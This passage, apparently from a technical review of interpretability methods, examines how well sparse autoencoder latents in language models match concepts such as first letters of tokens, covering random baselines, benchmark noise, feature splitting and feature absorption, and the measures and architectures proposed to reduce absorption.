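A description such as "words starting with S" is a claim about when a latent fires. If a latent with a random encoder direction fired on nearly all words starting with S and almost nothing else, the description would still be correct. A random baseline matters for the further claim that the SAE has discovered one of the model's own concepts.

Benchmark averages also provide little information about any particular latent. If 1% of texts are positive, a latent that correctly classifies 69% of positive texts and 69% of negative ones has a precision of 2.2%. Raising both rates to 72% increases precision to only 2.5%. Neither latent should be labeled with the concept, so these averages mostly compare SAEs on concepts for which no single latent is good enough. They aren't evidence that a random SAE would contain a latent with an F1 of 0.9 on a rare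 concept.

To check a latent, the tester can repeat the search for the same concept in several random SAEs of the same size and compare the best latent from each with the trained latent on new data. If the random SAEs reach an F1 of 0.3 and the trained latent reaches 0.8, the size of the dictionary does not explain the match. If the random SAEs reach 0.75, the concept is probably easy to detect from many directions, and the match is poor evidence that the trained SAE isolated it.

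### Untrained SAEs and edited images

Klotz and colleagues built a correction of this kind into their score for image models. After finding the group of latents that best matched each attribute, they ran the same search on an untrained SAE of the same size and subtracted its score:

$$\Delta F_1 = F_1(\text{trained}) - F_1(\text{untrained}).$$

The correction is necessary because the untrained score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. This happened with both image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and on both datasets, one of birds and one of everyday scenes. Without the correction, a larger SAE would look better just because it has more candidates.

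Even after the correction, a larger dictionary often gave a better match, but not always. On bird images with CLIP, the corrected score peaked at 2,048 latents for TopK SAEs, but at 512 or 256 for two other types. All the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations.

The correction does not remove confounds. For the annotation "sports ball", one SAE's best latent responded most strongly to four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore also tested the latents on their edited pairs of images, made with an image model. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds, in which one attribute value replaces another, and 2,534 pairs of scenes, in which one kind of object disappears.

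For each pair, they checked whether the matched group of latents changed its answer. The change $\delta$ is 1 if the group starts to fire, −1 if it stops, and 0 if nothing changes. The response score is

$$\text{response} = \bar{\delta}_{\text{added}} - \bar{\delta}_{\text{removed}},$$

where the bars are averages over all pairs. A perfect group would score 2 on birds. It would score 1 on scenes, because those edits only remove objects.

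Match and response often moved in different directions. For TopK SAEs on birds with CLIP, the match kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the response peaked early and then fell sharply. On scenes, the match improved and then levelled off as dictionaries grew, but the response declined in the largest dictionaries for three of the four types of SAE. Across all SAEs on scenes, the two scores had almost no correlation for matched groups and a negative correlation for matched single latents. The response declined less with DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs kept improving on birds.

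Klotz and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries can correlate with an attribute without encoding it. This is plausible, but a larger dictionary may also divide a concept more finely, so that an edited bird activates a related latent outside the matched group. The edits are also imperfect. The researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic check and rejected about 11%. But poor edits lower the response at every dictionary size, so they don't easily explain why the response falls as dictionaries grow.

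The largest of these dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, so the best size may be different for language models. The method would be easier to use with text, because a tester can often change one word and leave the rest alone.

### How much scores change between reruns

Even with the same SAE and the same model, a score can change when the tester reruns the benchmark, because the random seed affects things like which examples it uses. Chanin measured this by running each benchmark five times on one SAE with about 65,000 latents. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because he estimated $s$ from only five runs, he used the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom to find the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level:

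$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4} \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SAEBench probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic scoring of descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |

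A difference of 0.03 between two SAEs on SAEBench's single-latent test is too small to trust if the test was run only once per SAE. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is about this size, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds. The sae-probes suite is much less noisy, which Chanin attributes to its larger number of datasets and more careful choice of regularisation.

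These thresholds cover only the noise from rerunning the benchmark, and retraining the SAE with another seed adds more. Chanin trained four versions of one type of SAE, differing in a single setting, with three seeds each. In SAEBench's single-latent test, a different version scored highest for each seed. The one-latent and five-latent scores from sae-probes, however, showed a small, consistent difference between the versions.

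The thresholds also apply to averages over many tasks, and the score of one latent on one concept is usually noisier. To estimate that noise, the tester can resample the test set with replacement perhaps a thousand times, keeping it the same size, and recalculate the score each time.

A latent and a probe should be compared on the same examples. Suppose the probe catches 840 of 1,000 positive examples and the latent catches 800. If these were two separate samples, the difference of 0.04 would have a standard error of 0.017. If both used the same examples, and the probe alone caught 60 while the latent alone caught 20, the standard error would be only 0.009. Resampling whole examples, keeping both answers for each, accounts for this pairing automatically.

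### Whether probing scores track quality

A score can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested this on artificial activations with known features, using 35 SAEs of five types. He ranked the SAEs by probing accuracy and compared this ranking with two others based on the true features. One ranked the SAEs by how closely their decoder directions matched the true directions, and the other by the F1 between the latents' firings and the features' firings. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings.

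| Concept the probe detects | Latents in the probe | Correlation with direction match | Correlation with firing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| One feature | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| A combination of features | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| A combination of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| A feature too rare for the SAE to include | 1 | 0.01 | −0.35 |

Probing accuracy was a reasonable guide to whether an SAE had learned the right directions, but generally a worse one to whether its latents fired at the right times. A latent's description is a claim about when it fires. Chanin explains that a probe can learn its own threshold, so weak firing on many wrong examples lowers its accuracy only slightly. Anyone checking a description should therefore report the precision and recall of the latent's actual firings alongside the probe's accuracy.

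Probing accuracy also stops distinguishing between SAEs once they are fairly good. With 16 latents and one feature to detect, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Other SAEBench metrics did worse. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, starts with a probe trained on data in which two attributes, such as profession and gender, always occur together. It then switches off the latents most related to the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Chanin also scored an artificial SAE whose latents matched the true features perfectly, and it ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the metric switched off 500 latents instead of the usual 10, SAEs with a better direction match tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64).

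## First letters of words

A token's first letter is one of the few concepts that a tester can label correctly for every input. Code can label a model's whole vocabulary this way, so the tester can list every token that a latent misses, not just those in a sample.

A language model receives each token as a single unit, not as a string of letters, so it can represent that "dog" starts with D only if it learned this during training. The tester can prompt the model to name a token's first letter. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with ten examples and found that it names first letters well for tokens of any length, although it gets worse at spelling out whole tokens as they get longer. A probe alone can't show that a model uses the information the probe detects, but the model needs first-letter information to answer these prompts correctly.

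### The design of the study

In a study first posted in 2024, Chanin and colleagues tested Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 that year.

Each prompt starts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". The researchers recorded the activations at the token "dog" rather than at the end of the prompt, where the model answers. In the early and middle layers, the letter information is still at the word itself. Around layer 18, the model moves it to the end of the prompt, and changing the activations at the word in later layers has little effect on the answer.

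Twenty-six probes, one for each first letter, were trained on 80% of the tokens. Matching each probe to a latent by encoder similarity gave 26 first-letter latents per SAE.

They also tested whether these latents affect the model's answers. They set the latent for the correct letter to zero and set the latent for another, randomly chosen letter to its average value on tokens that start with that letter. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this shifted much of the model's probability to the new letter on average, but the edit worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. It worked better with smaller SAEs, and best with an L0 between 75 and 150. The latents therefore carry spelling information that the model uses, but the test doesn't show that they fire on the right tokens.

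### Precision and recall against sparsity

The F1 of the first-letter latents varied widely between SAEs, and none matched the probes. Chanin and colleagues found that letter latents tend to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0. So when a latent described as "starts with S" doesn't fire in a low-L0 SAE, that is weak evidence that the token doesn't start with S, and when it fires in a high-L0 SAE, that is weak evidence that the token does.

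The best L0 depends on the letter, so no single intermediate value is best for all of them. It was around 30 to 50 for most letters, but the lowest available for rare letters such as Z. Base rates probably explain part of this, since a latent for a rare letter must have very few false firings, and sparse SAEs tend to have such latents.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, repeated the test on the same model with 36 newer SAEs from SAEBench. They used 168,964 tokens and took the activations after layer 12, where a probe identified the first letter with 95.8% accuracy. Their test set has about 1,300 tokens per letter on average, enough to measure recall precisely for a typical letter. The table shows averages over the 26 letters for five of the SAEs. The last column counts the letters for which a latent fires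 on at least half of the tokens, which should be one.

| Type of SAE | Latents | L0 | Precision | F1 | Letters covered by one latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4,000 | 40 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| TopK | 65,000 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| TopK | 65,000 | 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| TopK | 65,000 | 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 8.9 |
| ReLU | 65,000 | 187 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.9 |

The three large TopK SAEs show the same trade-off as Gemma Scope. With an L0 of 40, the average latent covers 0.3 letters, so for at least 70% of the letters, the chosen latent fires on less than half of that letter's tokens. With an L0 of 640, the average latent covers nearly nine letters, so labeling it with a single letter would be wrong.

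With the same L0 of 40, the SAE with 4,000 latents had a much higher F1 than the one with 65,000. Each first letter covers about 4% of tokens on average, while the average latent in the larger SAE fires on only 0.06%. The larger SAE has room for many more specific latents, which can take the letter latent's place among the 40 active on each token.

### One letter, two latents

Some letters have more than one good latent. In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, latent 7657 fires on words that start with an upper-case L, such as "LIFT" and "Louise", and latent 7112 fires on words that start with a lower-case one. This is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several latents that each cover a recognisable part of it. Splitting is more common in sparser SAEs.

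The strongest examples for latent 7112 include "la" in the middle of the Croatian word *naplaćuje*, which the model splits into several tokens, one of which starts with L. The latent activates correctly on that token, but "words starting with lower-case l" would be the wrong description. The study tests tokens, so a description should refer to tokens rather than words.

Chanin and colleagues measured splitting with k-sparse probes, using a threshold of a 0.03 rise in F1 when latents are added to the probe. By this rule, the letter L is split but N is not, because adding latents hardly changed the F1 for N.

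A simple case shows what this rule can detect. Suppose the first latent fires on 80% of a letter's tokens and on nothing else, so its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.80}{1 + 0.80} = 0.889.$$

If a second latent adds another 5% of the letter's tokens without any false firings, recall rises to 0.85 and F1 rises by 0.030 to 0.919, just enough to count. A latent for a single word would add far less than 5% of the tokens, so the rule counts divisions into a few large parts but not exceptions for individual words.

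When separate latents fire on upper-case and lower-case L, the description is easy to repair. The tester can narrow it to "tokens starting with lower-case l" and check it against case-sensitive annotations. Anyone who needs a detector for both cases can count either latent firing as a match. Both repairs work because a short rule predicts which latent will fire on a new token. With absorption, no such rule would predict that the latent for S does not fire on "short", so Chanin and colleagues treat it as a separate and more serious problem.

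Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a fault. Chanin and colleagues say it isn't necessarily a problem, because either one general latent or two specific ones may be more useful, depending on the purpose. *Feature Hedging* (2025) counts splitting against an SAE, on the grounds that a general concept should have a general latent. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* suggests that the model itself may represent "is capital L" and "is lowercase L" separately, rather than as a single "is letter L" concept. If so, the SAE has divided the concept correctly and the annotation is too broad.

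The design of the SAE also affects splitting. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) applied the first-letter measure to SAEs with 24,000 latents for GPT-2 small. Matryoshka SAEs and Tree SAEs, which both encourage general latents, did better than TopK. Matryoshka SAEs train a smaller group of latents to reconstruct the activations on its own, and Tree SAEs let a specific latent fire only when its more general parent does. A third design, based on the matching pursuit algorithm, did worse than TopK, although it had the best reconstructions.

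Zhang and colleagues used a much looser measure of splitting. They took the tokens on which a letter's latent fired in a TopK SAE with 4,000 latents, then counted the latents in the SAE with 65,000 latents that had at least half of their tokens in that set. With an L0 of 40 in both SAEs, the median was 579 latents per letter, which together covered 75% of the tokens. This overstates how far the spelling concept has split, because a latent for the word "dog" would count as a fragment of D even if it represented only the animal. The count does indicate how many specific latents a large SAE has for the tokens that one letter latent covers in a small SAE.

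Some narrower concepts have no good latent of their own. Zhang and colleagues looked for latents that detect a given first letter only in tokens with a leading space, which usually begin a new word. In the SAE with 4,000 latents, the best single latent had an average F1 of 0.47. Requiring both the letter's latent and a latent for leading spaces to fire raised this to 0.71. The SAE represented the narrower concept as a combination of two latents, which a search for a single latent would have missed.

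### Letters near the start

Even a latent that fires on nearly all tokens starting with a given letter may represent something slightly different. For each letter and SAE, Zhang and colleagues found the latent that fires on the fewest tokens while covering at least 70% of those starting with that letter. They counted it as a match if at least 70% of its firings were on tokens starting with the letter. Only 5% of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter had a match. Choosing the latent with the highest F1 score instead also gave 5%.

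This figure covers some SAEs that few people would choose for this purpose, with an L0 as high as 694, while Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the typical range. None of the 36 SAEs is the JumpReLU type that Chanin and colleagues tested, so 5% is not an estimate for Gemma Scope.

The errors follow a pattern, however. In 55% of the combinations, the latent fired on nearly all tokens starting with its letter (median recall 0.97) without covering any other whole letter, but it fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as it should have. Many of the extra tokens had the letter second. Depending on the letter, the latents fired on 25–90% of tokens with the letter second but not first, compared with 3–27% of tokens with it in neither position. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest the description "the letter near the start".

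This description fits better than "starts with the letter", but it isn't exact either. The paper gives "getBean" and "listBox" as examples of extra tokens for B. In both, the B comes fairly late but begins the second word of a compound, so the latent may also respond to letters that start a new part of a token.

They also had a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, write a rule for each latent from tokens on which the latent did and didn't fire. One rule for B scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The held-out sample contained fixed numbers of tokens of each kind, so it had too few of the ordinary tokens that a broad rule wrongly accepts. With most concepts, a tester would have only the sample and might not notice the problem.

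The full vocabulary also helps to explain the misses. When a latent covered its letter but fired too widely, most of the tokens it missed were not English. For example, the latent for B missed Indonesian verbs that start with *ber-*. The probe identified the first letter of only 36% of the missed tokens, but 97% of the tokens on which the latent fired. The model represents the first letters of these words weakly, so most of these misses are not failures of the SAE.

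### How far the result extends

The original study covers one task, one type of SAE and mainly one small model. Later researchers have reused the task widely. SAEBench includes it in a benchmark for more than 200 SAEs of seven types, trained on Gemma 2 2B and the still smaller Pythia-160M. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies it to GPT-2, averaging only over letters for which the probe has an F1 above 0.6, so that letters the model hardly represents don't lower an SAE's score. These follow-ups test newer SAEs, but Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and GPT-2 from 2019, so they don't show whether the results hold for a current large model.

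The scores also don't directly measure performance on ordinary text. The test counts every token in the vocabulary once, so missing a very common word lowers recall as much as missing a fragment that almost never appears. If a latent misses mainly common words, its recall will be lower in ordinary text than in the test.

First letters are also an unusual concept because every token in the test has exactly one, whatever the context. Whether a review is negative depends on many tokens together, and people may disagree about the answer. The exact precision and recall of a letter latent are therefore weak evidence of how well a sentiment latent tracks sentiment.

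This pattern of errors probably extends to other concepts, particularly general categories with many specific members. Zhang and colleagues also tested lists of English words, such as weekdays and months. These lists often had their own latents, but 60% of those latents fired mostly on tokens where the latent for the broader group, such as "time", did not fire. For random subsets of the same size, this happened only 13% of the time. An SAE can therefore lack a hierarchy that seems obvious to people, for meanings as well as for spelling.

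Chanin and colleagues discuss the objection that it is unfair to compare a latent with a probe trained for the same task. They reply that they chose latents that look like letter detectors when a person inspects their firings, and that such latents should behave as their firings suggest. This is a good reason to test a latent's description, but it doesn't require the latent to match the probe. A latent that fires on every token with B near the start may detect that concept consistently, in which case only the description "starts with B" is wrong.

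## Why a latent misses cases that the probe catches

Latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent, does not fire on the token "short", although the probe classifies the token correctly and Gemma 2 2B can output its first letter. Chanin and colleagues traced the missing information to latent 1085 in the same SAE, which fires on variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the S tokens it detects, so the two contribute about the same amount along the probe direction. The reconstruction of "short" therefore contains roughly as much "starts with S" as the reconstruction of any other S token.

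To find out whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time, which is called ablation, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. They defined the preference as

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l,$$

where $g_y$ is the model's output score for the correct letter and the sum covers the other 25 letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect of even 0.5.

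Latent 1085 also carries other information about the word "short", which could have caused this effect. The researchers therefore removed the probe direction $p$ (scaled to length one) from the latent's decoder direction $d$,

$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p,$$

and repeated the experiment. Ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. The part they removed makes up only about 1.4% of the direction's squared length (0.12²), but the model's answer depended on it.

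### Why training favours absorption

Feature absorption happens because it makes the SAE sparser without making its reconstructions worse. Chanin and colleagues prove this for the two-latent example given earlier, in which the activations are $f_1$ on "sun" and $f_1 + f_2$ on "short". Here $f_1$ ("starts with S") is the parent feature and $f_2$ ("short") is its child, which never occurs without it. The earlier example showed full absorption, but in the proof a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree:

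| | Encoder | Decoder | Value on "sun" | Value on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ | 1 | $1-\delta$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ | 0 | 1 |

With $\delta = 0$, each latent represents one feature. With $\delta = 1$, the parent latent does not fire on "short" at all. The reconstruction of "short" is

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2,$$

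which is correct for every $\delta$, and so is the reconstruction of "sun". The reconstruction error therefore gives training no reason to prefer one value of $\delta$ over another.

The sparsity penalty does. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features occur and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone. The expected sum of the latent values is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

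If the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, then $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, and full absorption lowers the sparsity penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned the absorbing solution. When the same features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly.

The proof places no limit on the length of the decoder directions, which could exaggerate the benefit. An SAE could halve a latent's values and double its decoder direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Many SAEs prevent this by keeping every decoder direction at length one. In the table, the child's decoder direction has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so part of the reduction in the penalty might come from this extra length.

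We can check by scaling that direction to length one and multiplying the child's encoder by $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The cost becomes

$$p_{11}\left(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}.$$

The factor after $p_{11}$ still falls as $\delta$ rises, from 2 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, because its slope, $-1 + \delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, is always negative. In the example, the sparsity loss falls from 0.30 to 0.27. Absorption therefore still reduces the loss, but only by about 60% as much as under the original formula.

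TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but they can use only a fixed number of latents per token. Full absorption reduces the number needed for "short" from two to one, so the SAE can use another latent to improve the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a small artificial SAE of a related type, BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens instead.

The argument also explains why absorption is worse in large, sparse SAEs. Absorption can make a parent latent miss "short" only if the SAE has a child latent for "short", and larger SAEs have more latents for single words. Stronger pressure toward sparsity increases the benefit of having one fewer active latent.

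*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for almost the opposite outcome, in which the SAE keeps a general direction such as "fruit" and loses the distinct directions for apples and pears. Its model has $k$ active children, each adding a detail of size $\alpha$ to the shared direction, and the two ways of coding them cost the same when the sparsity penalty is

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Replacing $k$ separate latents with one shared latent removes $k-1$ penalties but adds a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it lowers the total loss only when the penalty exceeds $\lambda_c$. The absorption of "short" adds no reconstruction error, so in the simple case above it lowers the loss under any positive penalty.

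### Partial absorption

In the proof, each feature always has the same strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary in their artificial data, the parent latent often fired weakly instead of not firing at all.

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
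| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These values fit the formula for decoders of length one, with $\delta = 0.78$. The child latent's value should then be $\sqrt{1+0.78^2} = 1.27$, and whenever the latent fires, it adds a fixed 0.78 of the parent's direction. The parent latent supplies the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When that strength is below 0.78, there is nothing left to supply, so the parent latent does not fire.

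So whether a tester counts such a token as a miss depends on both the threshold and how strongly the parent feature is present.

Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. In another experiment, 5% of the child feature's occurrences were without the parent feature. The parent latent activated at 1.00 when the parent feature occurred alone and at 0.67 when the child was also present. A concept can therefore lose part of its signal to any feature that usually occurs with it, not only to its subcategories.

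### Measuring absorption by ablation

A miss counts as absorption only if another latent carries the missing information. Chanin and colleagues measure this for each letter as follows:

1. Choose the letter's main latents with a k-sparse probe, adding a latent as long as it raises the F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the test tokens that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
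3. For each token, estimate how much ablating each latent would lower the model's preference $m$ for the correct letter.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

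The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They say any similarity threshold between 0 and 0.05 works about equally well, because absorbing latents usually have a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15. The required lead, which they set at 1.0, could be anything from 0.5 to 3.0.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and some trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, and varied widely between letters.

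The measure is deliberately conservative. It misses cases in which several latents share the missing information, and cases of partial absorption in which a main latent still fires weakly. It also needs a prompt that makes the model use the concept in a one-token answer. In Gemma 2 2B, it stops working after layer 17, because information about the first letter has by then moved to the end of the prompt.

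### Measuring absorption by projection

SAEBench replaces the ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. Karvonen and colleagues add up how much each latent contributes along the probe direction:

1. Train the probes and choose the main latents as before.
2. For each token that the probe classifies correctly, calculate every latent's contribution, $c_i = z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$, and the total in the model's own activations, $x \cdot p$.
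3. Add up the main latents' contributions to get $M$. If $M$ is at least $x \cdot p$, the token's absorption score is 0.
4. Otherwise, add up the positive contributions of all other latents to get $A$. The token's score is $A/(A+M)$.
5. Average the scores over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose $x \cdot p$ is 10. If the main latents contribute nothing and another latent contributes 9, the score is 1. If the main latents contribute 6 and others contribute 3, the score is 0.33. The measure therefore includes partial absorption and absorption by several latents, both of which Karvonen and colleagues had often seen when inspecting SAEs by hand.

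But the score can also be positive when there is no real absorption. Suppose the main latent contributes 9.5 out of a total of 10. Five unrelated latents happen to point slightly towards the probe and contribute 0.3 each, while others point slightly away and contribute −1.0 in total. The negative contributions don't count towards $A$, so the score is 1.5/11, or 0.14, although the main latent contributes 95% of the total. SAEBench has settings that could exclude such latents, for example by requiring a minimum similarity to the probe, but by default they exclude none.

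### Where the two measures disagree

Researchers developed and tested both measures on first letters. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (Jakub Dvořák, 2026) applied them to whether a token is capitalised, another property that code can label. It used Gemma Scope SAEs and counted a token under the projection measure only if a single latent other than the main ones clearly dominated, by a ratio of 3.

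| Property | Projection measure | Ablation measure |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised | 0.12 (random directions: 0.03) | 0 of 273 tokens in Gemma 2 9B, 0 of 727 in Gemma 2 2B |
| First letter | 0.53 | 0.045 in Gemma 2 9B |

For capitalisation, the projection measure detected more absorption than it did for random directions, while the ablation measure detected none. Dvořák concludes that the projection measure appears to overestimate absorption for this property.

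He ruled out the possibility that the model couldn't do the task, since Gemma 2 9B identified capitalised tokens with an accuracy of 0.91. He also ruled out a failure of the ablation measure at that layer, since it found absorption for first letters there. When he made the first-letter task harder, until the model's accuracy was also about 0.9, the measure still found absorption at a rate of roughly 0.02 to 0.035.

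The evidence is limited, as Dvořák acknowledges. The projection result comes from only 130 tokens, and its 95% confidence interval (0.077 to 0.191) slightly overlaps the one for random directions (0.014 to 0.081). Capitalisation was the only new property with enough data, since the others, such as common suffixes, had only 9 to 33 tokens each. All the SAEs were of one type and came from one family of models. He also requires a dominant latent, whereas SAEBench by default counts any number of latents, so 0.12 does not estimate how much SAEBench overstates absorption.

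Dvořák's result of zero is good evidence that the model does not rely on any single substitute latent for capitalisation, but it does not show that the main latent has high recall. The ablation measure counts only cases in which one latent has a much larger effect than all others. If the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents, as Dvořák suggests it may, the measure would give zero however many capitalised tokens the main latent missed.

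The ablation measure also depends on how well the model does the task. As Dvořák raised the model's first-letter accuracy from 0.53 to 0.97, the ablation rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030, although the SAE stayed the same. The projection measure stayed at about 0.60. A low ablation rate on a task that the model does poorly is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has no absorption.

To check a description, a tester can measure recall directly without settling this dispute. The two measures matter for explaining the misses, but absorption does not explain all of them. Zhang and colleagues looked for absorption in the SAEBench SAEs, choosing up to 11 main latents for each letter. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, these latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens because the SAEs had no latent for the letter, and no other latent had absorbed the rest.

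### SAEs designed to reduce absorption

Choosing a smaller or less sparse SAE reduces absorption but doesn't remove it, so researchers have changed how SAEs train. The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tested on Gemma 2 2B. Its training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested groups of latents:

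$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, with $m$ set to 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536. (The full loss has another term that keeps latents from becoming inactive.) The first 2,048 latents probably don't include one for "short". If the "starts with S" latent in that group didn't fire on "short", no other latent in the group would supply the first letter, and the group's reconstruction error would rise. The "starts with S" latent therefore has to keep firing, even though a larger group may contain a latent for the word.

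At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It also needed only one latent per letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

Karvonen and colleagues confirmed that Matryoshka SAEs have the least absorption in the usual range of L0. They also found that absorption increased with dictionary size in every other design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. With an L0 above 200, Matryoshka SAEs often lost their overall advantage on the benchmark.

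Tree SAEs address absorption more directly, with the rule that a child latent can fire only with its parent. If "short" were a child of "starts with S", it could never fire in its parent's place. Cao and colleagues found that Tree and Matryoshka SAEs did better than TopK SAEs on absorption, as they had on splitting, and that matching pursuit SAEs did worse on both. However, many latents in a Tree SAE never fire, and the rule applies only to pairs that the SAE has linked during training.

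A parent latent can also fire whenever its child does without the two being related. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", that also fired weakly whenever a latent for words like "Republican" did. Weak firings like these could raise a latent's recall while lowering its precision. A tester should therefore compare both precision and recall when a new SAE design is reported to reduce absorption.

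*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes SASA, an SAE that switches whole groups of latents on or off together, so one group can represent a concept that varies along several directions. The GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active on each token. In the first-letter evaluation, SASA's main latents for a letter were all weak or inactive while another latent represented the letter on 8.7% of tokens. With BatchTopK, this happened on 21.4% of tokens.

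BatchTopK was the best ordinary design in this GPT-2 test, ahead of Matryoshka, whereas Matryoshka had a large advantage in Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 is a much smaller model, and the SAEs here had an L0 of 120, but the study does not establish which difference matters. A good absorption score in one model is therefore not enough reason to trust the same architecture's latents in another.

### Concept families beyond letters

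Absorption also affects concepts defined by meaning. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on a small language model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for each name and also a general latent that still fired on both.

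The SASA study measured the effect for ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. It used ordinary text instead of a list of tokens. The table shows projection scores averaged over three training runs on GPT-2.

| SAE | Family absorption | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 52.7% | 18.0 |
| BatchTopK | 55.2% | 1.4 |
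| Matryoshka | 46.4% | 3.6 |
| SASA | 23.9% | 4.4 |

In the ordinary SAEs, latents other than the main ones therefore carried about half of the family's representation. For first letters, that share was 25.3% with BatchTopK. So the first-letter task doesn't seem to exaggerate the problem, although the two results also come from different types of text.

SASA scored lower partly because the researchers scored each SASA group of six directions as one unit, but scored single latents in the other SAEs. A group can cover more of a family than a single latent can. When the researchers reduced the group size to two, SASA's family absorption rose to 43.4%, not far below Matryoshka's. On first letters, where they scored SASA's latents individually, reducing the group size raised absorption less, from 11.3% to 13.9%, so SASA's advantage there is harder to attribute to group size.

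Larger groups are also harder to describe. In the usual automatic test, descriptions of SASA groups scored 83.2%, compared with 86.3–88.4% for latents in the ordinary SAEs. A group that covers all the weekdays may miss fewer of them, but a tester also has to find out what each direction in the group represents.

### Feature hedging

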